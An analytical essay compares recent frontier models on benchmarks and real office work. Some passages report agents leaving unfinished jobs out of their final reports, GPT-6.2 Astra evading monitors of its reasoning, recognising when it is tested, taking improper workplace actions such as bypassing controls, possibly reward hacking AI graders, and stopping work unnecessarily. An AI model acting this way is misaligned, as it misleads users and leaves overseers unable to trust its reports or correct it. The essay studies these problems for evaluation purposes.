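An invented comparison shows how much this can hide. Two agents each attempt 100 jobs and finish 80 of them:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
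| Jobs finished | 80 | 80 |
| Jobs not finished, and reported as such | 18 | 5 |
| Jobs not finished, with no mention of it | 2 | 15 |
| Benchmark score | 80% | 80% |
| Jobs that appear finished | 82 | 95 |
| Share of those that are not | 2% | 16% |

The benchmark rates Agents C and D equally. Agent C reports 18 of its 20 failures, so a user can go straight to those. A user of Agent D has to check 95 jobs to find the 15 that failed, or accept that about one in six is wrong. Agent D might seem better at first because it reports fewer problems.

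A tester could correct this by subtracting marks for unreported failures. At one mark each, Agent C would score 78 and Agent D 65. Artificial Analysis already does something similar for factual questions, where a wrong answer lowers a model's score more than declining to answer does. This is harder with agents because the tester needs a reliable record of which obstacles each agent detected, and somebody has to read the final messages.

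The record of commands and error messages is the best source for finding what a model left out, because an error message from a missing file appears there regardless of what the model writes about it. A model's written reasoning may also reveal what it noticed, but reasoning has become less dependable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to the overview that Mowshowitz reviewed.

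### Sol's answers about code

In independent testing on SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, the part of the Coding Agent Index in which an agent answers questions about an existing codebase, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than GPT-6.1 Sol to omit key facts from its answers. GPT-6.2 Sol also scored 14 points lower.

A typical question might be why a website logs some users out after five minutes. In this invented case, a full answer would explain that a timer ends each session, that a separate setting shortens the timer for certain accounts, and where a programmer can change that setting. If Sol explained the timer but left out the setting, its answer would be accurate but incomplete, and it would get no marks because the marking is all-or-nothing.

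As on GDPx, such marking can turn a small change in a model into a large change in its score. If each question required five facts, a model that included each fact 92% of the time would pass about 66% of the questions, and one that included each fact 88% of the time would pass about 53%. So Sol's answers may be only slightly less complete than before, even though its score fell by 14 points, or about 17 of the 124 questions. The drop is probably real, because it is more than three times its standard error of about 4 points.

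Artificial Analysis reported these omissions for Sol, not for Astra, whose overall score on the Coding Agent Index stayed flat. If Astra had also lost 14 points on the questions, it would have needed to gain a total of 14 points on the other two tests to keep its overall score flat. That is possible, but there is no evidence for it, so Sol's 14-point fall should not count against Astra.

Sol's omissions also differ from those in OpenAI's tests. In Blocker Deception, the model leaves out a fact about its own work that it had certainly encountered. When Sol leaves a fact out of an answer about code, it may have found the fact and dropped it, or it may never have looked in the right file. "Deception" would be the wrong word for an answer that is only less thorough, though such an answer can still lead a developer to make a serious mistake.

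Training Sol to be concise could explain both findings. Artificial Analysis did not test this, but could easily do so by asking Sol the same questions with an instruction to include every relevant detail. If Sol regained most of the 14 points, the cause would be brevity rather than trouble finding or understanding the facts. The instructions that OpenAI added to Codex may not help with missing facts, because a reminder to report obstacles doesn't tell a model to explain a codebase more fully.

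### Where Astra's behaviour improved

GPT-6.2 Astra got worse in some respects, but the safety overview describes both new models as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those that resemble long agent jobs. OpenAI also found that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

OpenAI's examples of such actions for GPT-6 Astra were unauthorised transactions, lost data, excessive access and bypassed controls. That model was already much less likely to do these things than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new models improved on a fairly good result. The improvement is consistent with Astra's high alignment score on GDPx.

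Mowshowitz was less impressed by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects tests to become more misleading and keeping models aligned to become harder as models become more capable, so he treats an unchanged score as a decline. This worry is reasonable for tests in general, but it can't explain a score that got worse, such as Astra's in Blocker Deception.

The system card also reports more signs that Astra could recognise when it was being tested, so it may behave worse in ordinary work than its results suggest. This weakens the good results more than the bad ones, because recognising a test is more likely to improve a model's behaviour than worsen it. OpenAI added a similar warning to GPT-6 Astra's card in September, saying that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

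The improvement in workplace behaviour makes honest reporting more important, because the more often an agent respects limits on its access, the more unfinished work it has to report. Suppose an agent needs customer records to finish a sales forecast but doesn't have permission to open them. It is right to leave the records alone rather than find a way around the restriction, but its forecast will then be incomplete. Companies that give Astra narrow permissions therefore have particular reason to ask it for a list of what it couldn't do.

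## Epoch AI's index and specialised rankings

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 tied for first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November, with 174 points each. Astra also came first in specialised tests of 3D design, robotics and formal mathematics, though some of those leads are too small to mean much. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, Astra scored 100% with one harness. With another, it scored 70.3% and Fable scored higher.

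### How the ECI compares models that took different tests

Few models have taken all of the benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines. A simple average of the available scores would favour models that had taken mostly easy tests. Epoch AI avoids this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test at the same time. For any model and test, the expected score is:

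Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. The slope, a, determines how sharply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose test X has a difficulty of 160, test Y has a difficulty of 175, and both have a slope of 0.1. Model A takes only X and scores 80%. Model B takes only Y and scores 48%. The formula gives both models an ability of about 174, so they tie even though they took different tests.

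The difficulties are estimated from the scores of other models tested on both benchmarks. If an older model scored 50% on X and 18% on Y, that would suggest Y is 15 points harder. Real scores are never perfectly consistent, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores.

This approach is called item response theory. According to the online explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's version comes from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" by Ho and colleagues, and Anthropic used the method to track its own progress when evaluating Claude Mythos Preview.

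The scale has no natural zero, so a model with 174 points is not "16% better" than one with 150. Its two fixed scores are 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025. For a sense of scale, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Unlike Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the ECI does not require anyone to choose weights. The selection of benchmarks still affects its estimates, because a field with many tests has more influence than a field with few.

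### How firm the tie is

Mowshowitz noted the tie in his review of Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also treated the two models as the leaders of the index.

Epoch AI gives most models a 90% interval, a range that probably contains the model's true ability. Among models released by August, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 points (159.3 to 165.8) and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6 (158.9 to 164.7). If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.2 are about as wide, each model's true ability could be anywhere from 171 to 177. One could easily be 2 or 3 points better than the other, which is about two months of progress at the recent rate.

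The best models have wider intervals than older ones. GPT-5.1's interval is only 2.3 points wide, partly because its score is close to the fixed score of GPT-5. The leaders' intervals are also wider because many tests have become too easy for them. With the slope from the example, models at 174 and 178 would score 98.8% and 99.2% on a test with a difficulty of 130, and a single badly written question could hide that difference. On test Y, the same two models would score 48% and 57%, but few tests are that hard.

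A model's score can also change when the model hasn't, because new results alter the estimates for all models. GPT-5.6 Sol had 161 points in Epoch AI's table and 162 in Lee's later article. A one-point difference between two dates is therefore not evidence of progress.

The gains since September are much larger than that. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 164, so OpenAI's model gained about 8 points and Anthropic's about 10. At the usual rate, a gain of 8 points would take about seven months, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

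### Mathematics and software engineering

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores from mathematics and software engineering benchmarks. Lee's figures are for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

The 3-point deficit in software engineering is weak evidence by itself, because even the overall scores of top models are uncertain by about 3 points in each direction, and the separate scores come from fewer tests. However, Datacurve's coding tests also suggest a deficit.

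These figures also show the main weakness of a single scale. The ECI treats ability as one quantity, so a model that is excellent at mathematics and weaker at programming gets a score in between. On a test with a difficulty of 167 and the slope from the example, a model at 170 would score 57% and a model at 164 would score 43%, which is a large difference for a customer who needs only one of the two skills.

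GPT-6.2 Astra may have the same imbalance as its predecessor, since its scores on coding tests have hardly changed. If so, it could be ahead of Fable 5.2 in mathematics and behind it in programming, even though the two are tied overall. A software company therefore can't infer from the tie that the two models will write equally good code.

### 3D design and robotics

Specialised tests avoid this problem by measuring one kind of work at a time. On three of them, Astra finished just ahead of both Fable 5.2 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol:

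| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-3D (Elo rating) | 1318 | 1271 | 1259 |
| AA-Robotics v0.1 | 79 | 75 | 78 |
| Autoform-Hard (tasks solved) | 49 of 56 | 48 of 56 | 48 of 56 |

AA-3D and AA-Robotics are tests by Artificial Analysis. In AA-3D, a model builds interactive 3D experiences and human graders judge the results. On the usual Elo scale, the expected share of wins for the higher-rated model is:

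Win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

Astra's 47-point lead over Fable gives it an expected win rate of 57%, so a grader who compared one scene from each model would prefer Fable's about 43 times out of 100. The lead is large enough to matter to a studio that generates thousands of scenes, but a designer who needs one scene could reasonably try both models and keep the better result.

Artificial Analysis announced the ratings without a margin of error or the number of comparisons. If every comparison were a direct contest between Astra and Fable, a 57% win rate would be two standard errors above an even split after about 220 comparisons. Fable's 12-point lead over Sol corresponds to a 52% win rate, which would take over 3,000 comparisons to establish by the same standard, so those two models are best treated as equal.

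AA-Robotics tests how well a language model can understand, plan and act in the real world. Artificial Analysis calls version 0.1 a research preview and is already adding harder tasks, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the basic ones. The current version therefore does little to distinguish between the leading models.

The announcement doesn't give the number of robotics tasks either. By the same method as for the Intelligence Index, Astra's 4-point lead over Fable would reach twice its standard error only if the test had at least about 440 tasks, and a research preview may well have fewer. The one-point difference between Astra and Sol is too small to rank one above the other.

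Another test, Ember-0, provides stronger evidence of Astra's ability in robotics. Mowshowitz reported that Astra scored 41%, compared with a previous best of 20%, and was also faster. Even if the test had only 20 tasks, the 21-point gap would be about twice its standard error.

### Formal mathematics

Vals AI runs Autoform-Hard, a set of 56 research-level tasks from Meta's AutoformBench. In each task, the model must prove a known theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A journal proof can skip details and cite earlier results, but in Lean those earlier results must also have formal proofs.

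Lean checks the solutions, so there is little room to dispute whether a model solved a given task. The ranking is less certain. Astra solved 49 tasks and Fable and Sol each solved 48, but the standard error of a score in this range is about 2.6 tasks, so the three models are effectively tied.

The extra task was a theorem that the mathematician Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006. It concerns graded algebras, which are algebraic systems built up in layers. The Gelfand–Kirillov dimension measures how fast such a system grows. Polynomials in two variables have dimension 2, and polynomials in three variables have dimension 3. Smoktunowicz proved that for a certain class of these systems the dimension cannot lie strictly between 2 and 3.

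*GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Astra proved the theorem without human help, with a limit of three hours and $200. Astra could not simply translate the published proof into Lean, because that proof relies on three major theorems that are not in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.

About 47 minutes into the attempt, Astra submitted a partial proof and reported that the task was unsolved. It had spent only about $8, and the benchmark's rules do not let a model give up before spending $20, so it had to continue. It completed the proof 39 minutes later by a different route. It defined a quantity it called "capacity", which measures how much a space grows when multiplied by a fixed set of building blocks. The finished proof has 1,794 lines and cost $21.58.

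Vals AI read all the code, checked the proof again from a clean copy of the task, and found no gaps or added assumptions. Schock (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra liefert Lean-Beweis für ein Mathe-Theorem*, pointed out that calling it the first formal proof of this theorem is Vals AI's own assessment. Even if the theorem had been formally proved before, Astra found an argument that does not appear in Smoktunowicz's paper, which is more impressive than a one-task lead.

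The $20 rule affected the ranking. If Vals AI had accepted Astra's first submission, Astra would have tied with Fable and Sol on 48. The rule was not necessarily unfair, since it may have helped the other models on other tasks. But the case suggests that users should sometimes tell Astra to keep going when it gives up on a hard problem. Astra also openly reported that it had failed, in contrast to the omissions in OpenAI's Blocker Deception test.

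### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a model learns something new. Each item is a turn-based game with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a way to win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve every game, and about 500 members of the public played them to provide a baseline. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with that baseline, so it gains little from trying moves at random until one works.

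No person or AI judge has to assess the play, because the game itself records each action and each completed level. The disputed part of the test is what the model may remember between moves. ARC Prize uses two harnesses:

- In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write.
- In the Provider Adapter harness, the model also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the provider's software condenses the history when it gets too long.

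The Standard harness is a little like playing chess while forgetting your reasoning after every move and having only your notepad to go by. Some models cope with this much better than others, but all three in this table do far better without the restriction:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

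Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported the scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Argon, and also found that Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, at 81.2%. That score is not comparable with Astra's 100%, because the two models played under different conditions. Under the same conditions, Fable was 11 points ahead of Astra.

The day after the release, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) put the perfect score in its headline. It was the first 100% by any model, but GPT-6 Astra had already reached 99.9%, which left almost no room for improvement. The 7.6-point improvement with the Standard harness is better evidence that the new model is stronger.

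The harness also changes how much the effort level affects the score. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at max. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 98.0% and 98.6%. Keeping the earlier reasoning also cut the cost of the whole run at max effort from $26,100 to about $17,300, because the model did not have to work things out again.

OpenAI found a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and condensed its history. ChatGPT and Codex already do both, so the Provider Adapter result is closer to what users of those products get. Companies building their own software on the API should check that both settings are on. ARC Prize's Standard harness is fairer for comparing the models themselves.

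### What the tests that Astra leads have in common

Chance and selective reporting could explain some of Astra's first places. If two equally good models took 20 tests, each would probably come first in about ten, and its developer could advertise those ten. Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI had selected the charts in its launch post, and that the two companies' best scores were similar in most of them. He also doubted Astra's first place on TasteVal, a test of judgement in experimental research, because the model might have had access to leaked answers.

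Astra leads Autoform-Hard by only a single task, and it ranks first on ARC-AGI-3 only with the more generous harness, so its clearest specialised strengths are 3D design and robotics. Both require a model to keep track of objects in space. If Astra is unusually good at this, it should also do well on spatial tests that don't involve attractive graphics or robots.

In Blueprint-Bench 2, a benchmark by the company Andon Labs, an agent draws floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs of the interior, according to Epoch AI. A fixed formula compares each plan with the real layout, mainly by checking which rooms connect to which. A random plan scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. People scored about 0.59 on some of the apartments.

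*Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025) uses photographs because they are common in models' training data, so the difficulty lies in working out the layout and scale. A clear win on this test would be better evidence of spatial ability than a win on AA-3D, where a grader may prefer a scene for its colours.

Another possible explanation is that Astra does best when it gets feedback as it works. Lean reports an error as soon as a step fails, and an ARC-AGI-3 game shows the result of every move. Fable led on HLE-Diamond and factual accuracy, where a model has to answer without such feedback. But Theo's compiler project does not fit this explanation, because Astra could have measured its progress there too.

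Mowshowitz's own explanation is that Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom", meaning that it can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This combination would help Astra on almost any benchmark, because test designers have to define success precisely before anyone can grade the results. The explanation fits the compiler project, where the first request was ambiguous. It explains less well why Astra beats Fable on some well-defined tests and loses on others.

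On these tests, Sol was one point behind Astra in robotics and one task behind in formal mathematics, at a much lower price. The only noticeable difference was in 3D design, where Astra had an expected win rate of 58%. A team with this kind of work could start with Sol and use Astra for the tasks that Sol fails.

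## Whether high scores carry over to everyday work

GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on Epoch AI's own office work than its benchmark scores suggest. Hong tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff normally do, and none met the standard expected of an employee on any task. Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Early users mostly disliked Astra, but SemiAnalysis argues that they were judging how pleasant it is to work with rather than how capable it is.

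### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The test grew out of an attempt by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, to automate Ho's own job. AI failed all of Ho's tasks, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). In October, Epoch AI tried the idea on a larger scale, with six models and 11 tasks. The tasks included designing graphics and drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The models also had to plan research projects.

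A model has to gather background information and use tools before it can produce anything, as in a real job. Epoch AI then grades the work by hand against a rubric of what it would require from a human employee. A score of 65% means the work met 65% of the rubric's items. At 100%, Epoch AI would be willing to leave the task to the model.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. Models can therefore meet the test's standard, but the test leaves out some of the work they do best.

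The leading OpenAI and Anthropic models had equal scores in October and very different ones in November:

| Developer | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |

Both companies' models improved by a similar amount on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks over the autumn, but only Anthropic's improved on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored the same as its predecessor on those tasks, though it may be somewhat better if the tasks changed between the two rounds of testing. The 17-point gap between the two companies' models in November is more reliable because both were tested in the same round.

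With so few tasks, luck could explain some of the gap. If the November round also had 11 tasks, and Fable's lead varied by about 25 points from task to task, the standard error of its average lead would be 25 ÷ √11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point lead would be more than twice that. Fable is probably better at Epoch AI's kind of work, but a research institute's tasks may not resemble those of a bank or a hospital.

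Epoch AI published the report on November 17, the day OpenAI released Astra. Marking by hand takes time, so Epoch AI probably tested the model before its release. OpenAI has said that some early reviewers missed last-minute improvements, and Epoch AI may have missed them too.

### The faults in the models' work

In the research tasks, Hong found that Astra and the other models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Even Fable, which had a much higher average, produced no work that Epoch AI would have accepted from an employee. OpenAI's launch page, by contrast, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

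A model can complete an experiment and still misunderstand it. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other AI models but set their token limit too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the setup, raised the limit and run the study again.

Fable 5.1 made a different kind of mistake when Epoch AI gave it many examples of the institute's graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model put so much information into the graph that the main point was hard to see. A human designer given the same request made a simple chart.

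An automatic test could easily miss both mistakes. A program can check that an experiment ran or that a graph contains the right numbers, but it is much harder to write one that detects a misleading conclusion or a cluttered design. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre at the level of a contractor, but not of an employee.

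Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias could affect any benchmark that uses AI judges. Using judges from several companies, as Artificial Analysis does, doesn't help if they all prefer the kind of work AI models produce.

### How useful a 65% result is

Hong and colleagues call a 65% score "a failed task", because an employer would reject the work or send it back. They also warn that the score doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automating the job, since the model may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

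Failed work can still save time if the faults are quick to find and fix. Suppose an analyst needs eight hours to write a report from scratch, and the rubric has 20 items. Astra's draft would miss 7 of them and Fable's about 4. If the analyst needs two hours to check either draft and 20 minutes to fix each fault, the total is 4 hours 20 minutes with Astra and 3 hours 20 minutes with Fable, both well under eight hours.

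But checking might take six hours if the analyst has to redo most of the calculations to find the faults. Astra's draft would then take 8 hours 20 minutes in total, longer than writing the report without it, and Fable's would save only 40 minutes. Astra also tends to leave obstacles out of its final messages, which makes checking harder because the analyst can't tell from the message which parts need the most attention.

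### What early testers thought of Astra

The early testers' opinions are impressions from their own projects, so they are useful for learning what can go wrong but not how often it does.

Theo Browne, the developer behind the compiler project, complained that Astra stopped unnecessarily and that its explanations were unreadable. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026) that Browne called it the worst model release in OpenAI's history. Matt Shumer, a former chief executive of the AI company HyperWrite, declined to recommend the model and called it basically unusable.

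Browne's criticism is more informative than Shumer's because Browne also lists Astra's strengths. Browne found Astra excellent at reviewing work, where it caught problems that other models missed, and thought it occasionally produced brilliant new solutions. Browne also praised its 3D work, games, computer use, improved code and instructions for other agents. The praise for 3D work is consistent with Artificial Analysis's test, in which human graders preferred Astra's scenes.

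Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, found GPT-6.2 Astra's writing too compressed and, like Browne, thought the model stopped too early. His team had liked the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. In their September review, *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, they said it had produced writing, consulting work and designs they wanted to keep. Their main complaints were that it did worse than Fable 5.1 on complicated apps and added unnecessary text and interface elements. Shipper's criticism of the new version is therefore unlikely to come from a general dislike of OpenAI.

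OpenAI's effort to make its models concise may have caused the change from adding too much to writing too little. OpenAI suggests that the same effort caused the unreported obstacles. If a reader has to read a dense paragraph three times, the lost time outweighs the benefit of using fewer tokens.

Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI at work, found Astra's results uneven, though this criticism partly applies to all current models. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes Fable, Anthropic's rival model, as "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Astra's uneven results alone are therefore not a reason to prefer Fable.

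Max Weinbach, a technology analyst, had a favourable view of Astra. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days after the release, described the early feedback as unpromising but stressed that it was too soon to judge. By November 27, Mowshowitz thought that most users disliked the model. This was one blogger's reading of public posts, and satisfied users have less reason to post.

凤凰网's headline that OpenAI's own staff had abandoned Astra is weak evidence against the model. The article's unnamed sources said that engineers used a fast version of GPT-6.2 Sol for their daily work. OpenAI recommends Sol for such work, so the engineers may have been following the company's advice.

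### Whether users only dislike Astra's manner

Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis noticed that people on Twitter were criticising Astra and praising Gemini 4 Neon, although Astra had scored nearly twice as high on GDPx. They trust the benchmark. They think most people who post about AI don't have problems hard enough to test the best models, so their opinions reflect how pleasant a model is.

The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If a chess grandmaster and a good club player each play ten games against beginners, both will probably win all ten. The beginners can judge which player was more polite but not which is stronger. Similarly, someone who asks two models for a simple website may get two good websites and prefer the model that explained its work better.

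Mowshowitz, although critical of Astra, made a similar observation about Anthropic's models, writing in a review of Fable 5.2 that for most purposes it would not be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5. Fable is 6 points ahead of Opus on Artificial Analysis's index, so even a fairly large difference in benchmark scores can go unnoticed in ordinary use.

But this argument can't explain Epoch AI's result. The tasks were hard enough that no model met the standard, and Astra scored 17 points below Fable. SemiAnalysis considers those two models clearly more intelligent than all others, and Astra scores slightly higher than Fable on its own benchmark. If intelligence determined performance on hard work, Astra should have done at least as well as Fable.

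Epoch AI's research tasks involve planning and running experiments on AI models, which is close to one of GDPx's own fields, the use of AI to build better AI. These are also the tasks where Hong described serious faults. SemiAnalysis could answer that Epoch AI's other tasks, such as drawing a clear chart, are outside the fields where the best models matter most.

A rubric for reports and graphics probably does partly reward good presentation, but presentation is part of the job. If a manager can't understand a report, the analyst has to rewrite it, however clever the analysis is. Separating presentation from ability makes more sense for a mathematical proof, which a computer can check without judging its style.

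Stopping too early is also a practical problem, not a matter of manner. If an agent stops after three steps of a ten-step job, someone has to notice and restart it. The compiler project was not an easy problem either, and Astra made the program slower.

Kan and colleagues agree that OpenAI's latest models are "extremely unpleasant to work with" and suggest a cause in their training. Developers use two main methods to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant:

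- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers.
- In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a reward when a grader approves of the result.

SemiAnalysis believes that OpenAI used a lot of reinforcement learning and had poor fine-tuning examples. This is an outsider's guess, but a plausible one. A model can learn to write clearly from good examples, whereas rewarding it for passing a test doesn't train it to explain the solution well.

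This explanation also weakens SemiAnalysis's case for trusting benchmarks. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results are easy to grade, and benchmark designers prefer the same tasks. Heavy reinforcement learning could therefore raise a model's benchmark scores more than its ability to do work like Epoch AI's. Hong and colleagues list ease of grading and training aimed at the tests among the reasons benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's effect on the economy.

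OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly accepted the criticism on the day of the release. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he said OpenAI still had work to do on making the models "nice to work with" and would prioritize this in future releases. He added that their abilities were extraordinary even if using them took "a little extra work". Altman, like SemiAnalysis, treated the problem as one of manner, but Epoch AI's result suggests that improving the models' manner alone would not be enough.

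### Whether Astra misunderstands what people want

Mowshowitz attributes the problem to poor judgement, describing Astra as having high intelligence but little wisdom. In this view, Astra is very useful to people who know how to ask or who can set up the work so that it needs little judgement.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "tidy up" a price list. The owner wants consistent spelling and no duplicates, but the agent also renames the products and rounds all the prices. The new list may look better to someone who has never seen the shop, but the owner has to undo half of the changes. With the instruction "correct the spelling, delete duplicates and change nothing else", the same agent might do the job perfectly.

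Most benchmarks resemble the second request, because their designers have to state the task precisely. The model usually can't ask a question, and no user depends on the result. A model that is bad at judging what people want would lose few marks on such a test but many on work like Epoch AI's, where it has to infer some requirements from examples.

Mowshowitz's view fits Epoch AI's result better than SemiAnalysis's view does, but not completely. On the research tasks, Hong mostly criticises weak research, such as settling for a first attempt. A model can follow a researcher's intent exactly and still produce no new ideas. The criticisms also apply to several models, so they don't show that poor judgement put Astra behind Fable.

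The unchanged 65% also does not support Mowshowitz's suggestion that misunderstanding the user is an old problem that has returned. If Astra had become much worse at understanding requests, its score would probably have fallen, unless improvements elsewhere made up for it. The scores are more consistent with Astra's performance staying the same while its main rival improved.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, also count against this view. According to 凤凰网, Astra at its highest effort needed 64.1% fewer actions than the human baseline on the 25 public games. Astra can evidently work out an unstated goal in some settings. But a game differs from an office job because it has a fixed goal and responds to every move. The shop owner may not answer until the next morning, after the agent has changed the whole list.

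Astra's high alignment score on GDPx is also hard to reconcile with a general lack of judgement. The model may have learned specific rules about privacy and permission without getting better at guessing what people want. If so, it would do well in a hospital's records system but still misread a vague request for a chart.

### Whether Astra is good at pleasing graders

Mowshowitz saw a tendency in Astra to aim for an AI grader's approval. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high mark in a way the designer didn't intend. For example, a model could use confident language and neat headings in a report to make a thin analysis look complete.

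If this explained Astra's high rankings, its best results should come from tests with AI graders. The known results don't show that:

| Test | How the work is marked | Astra compared with Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoform-Hard | A computer checks each step of a proof | One task ahead |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Automatic tests | Ahead |
| HLE-Diamond | Comparison with known answers | Behind |
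| AA-3D | People judge the result | Ahead |
| Epoch AI's own work | People use a detailed rubric | 17 points behind |

A proof checker rejects a false step however confidently it is written. Astra's success on hard mathematics and science is therefore real, even if Mowshowitz is right about AI graders. His suspicion is more reasonable for long documents and business projects, where testers use AI judges. Testers could check it by having people grade the same documents without knowing which model wrote them.

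The table also shows that Astra doesn't always do badly when people judge its work, since it beat Fable in AA-3D, where a grader can decide by looking at a finished scene. Epoch AI's staff know the subject well and grade against a list of requirements, so they would mark down an attractive graph with a misleading message. Astra may be better at making a good impression than at meeting every requirement, but one test of each kind is too little evidence to be sure.

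The Remote Labor Index is another useful comparison because it uses real freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good. Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the older GPT-6 Astra. A score for GPT-6.2 Astra would show whether its weakness at Epoch AI's work extends to other paid work.

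Epoch AI could distinguish between the explanations more directly by repeating its test and giving Astra each task twice, first with the usual request and then with every rubric item in the instructions. If Astra scored much higher the second time, its main problem would be working out what people want, which customers could reduce by writing better instructions. If its score hardly changed, it would lack some of the skills the work requires. Fable would need the same two rounds, since clearer instructions would probably help it too.
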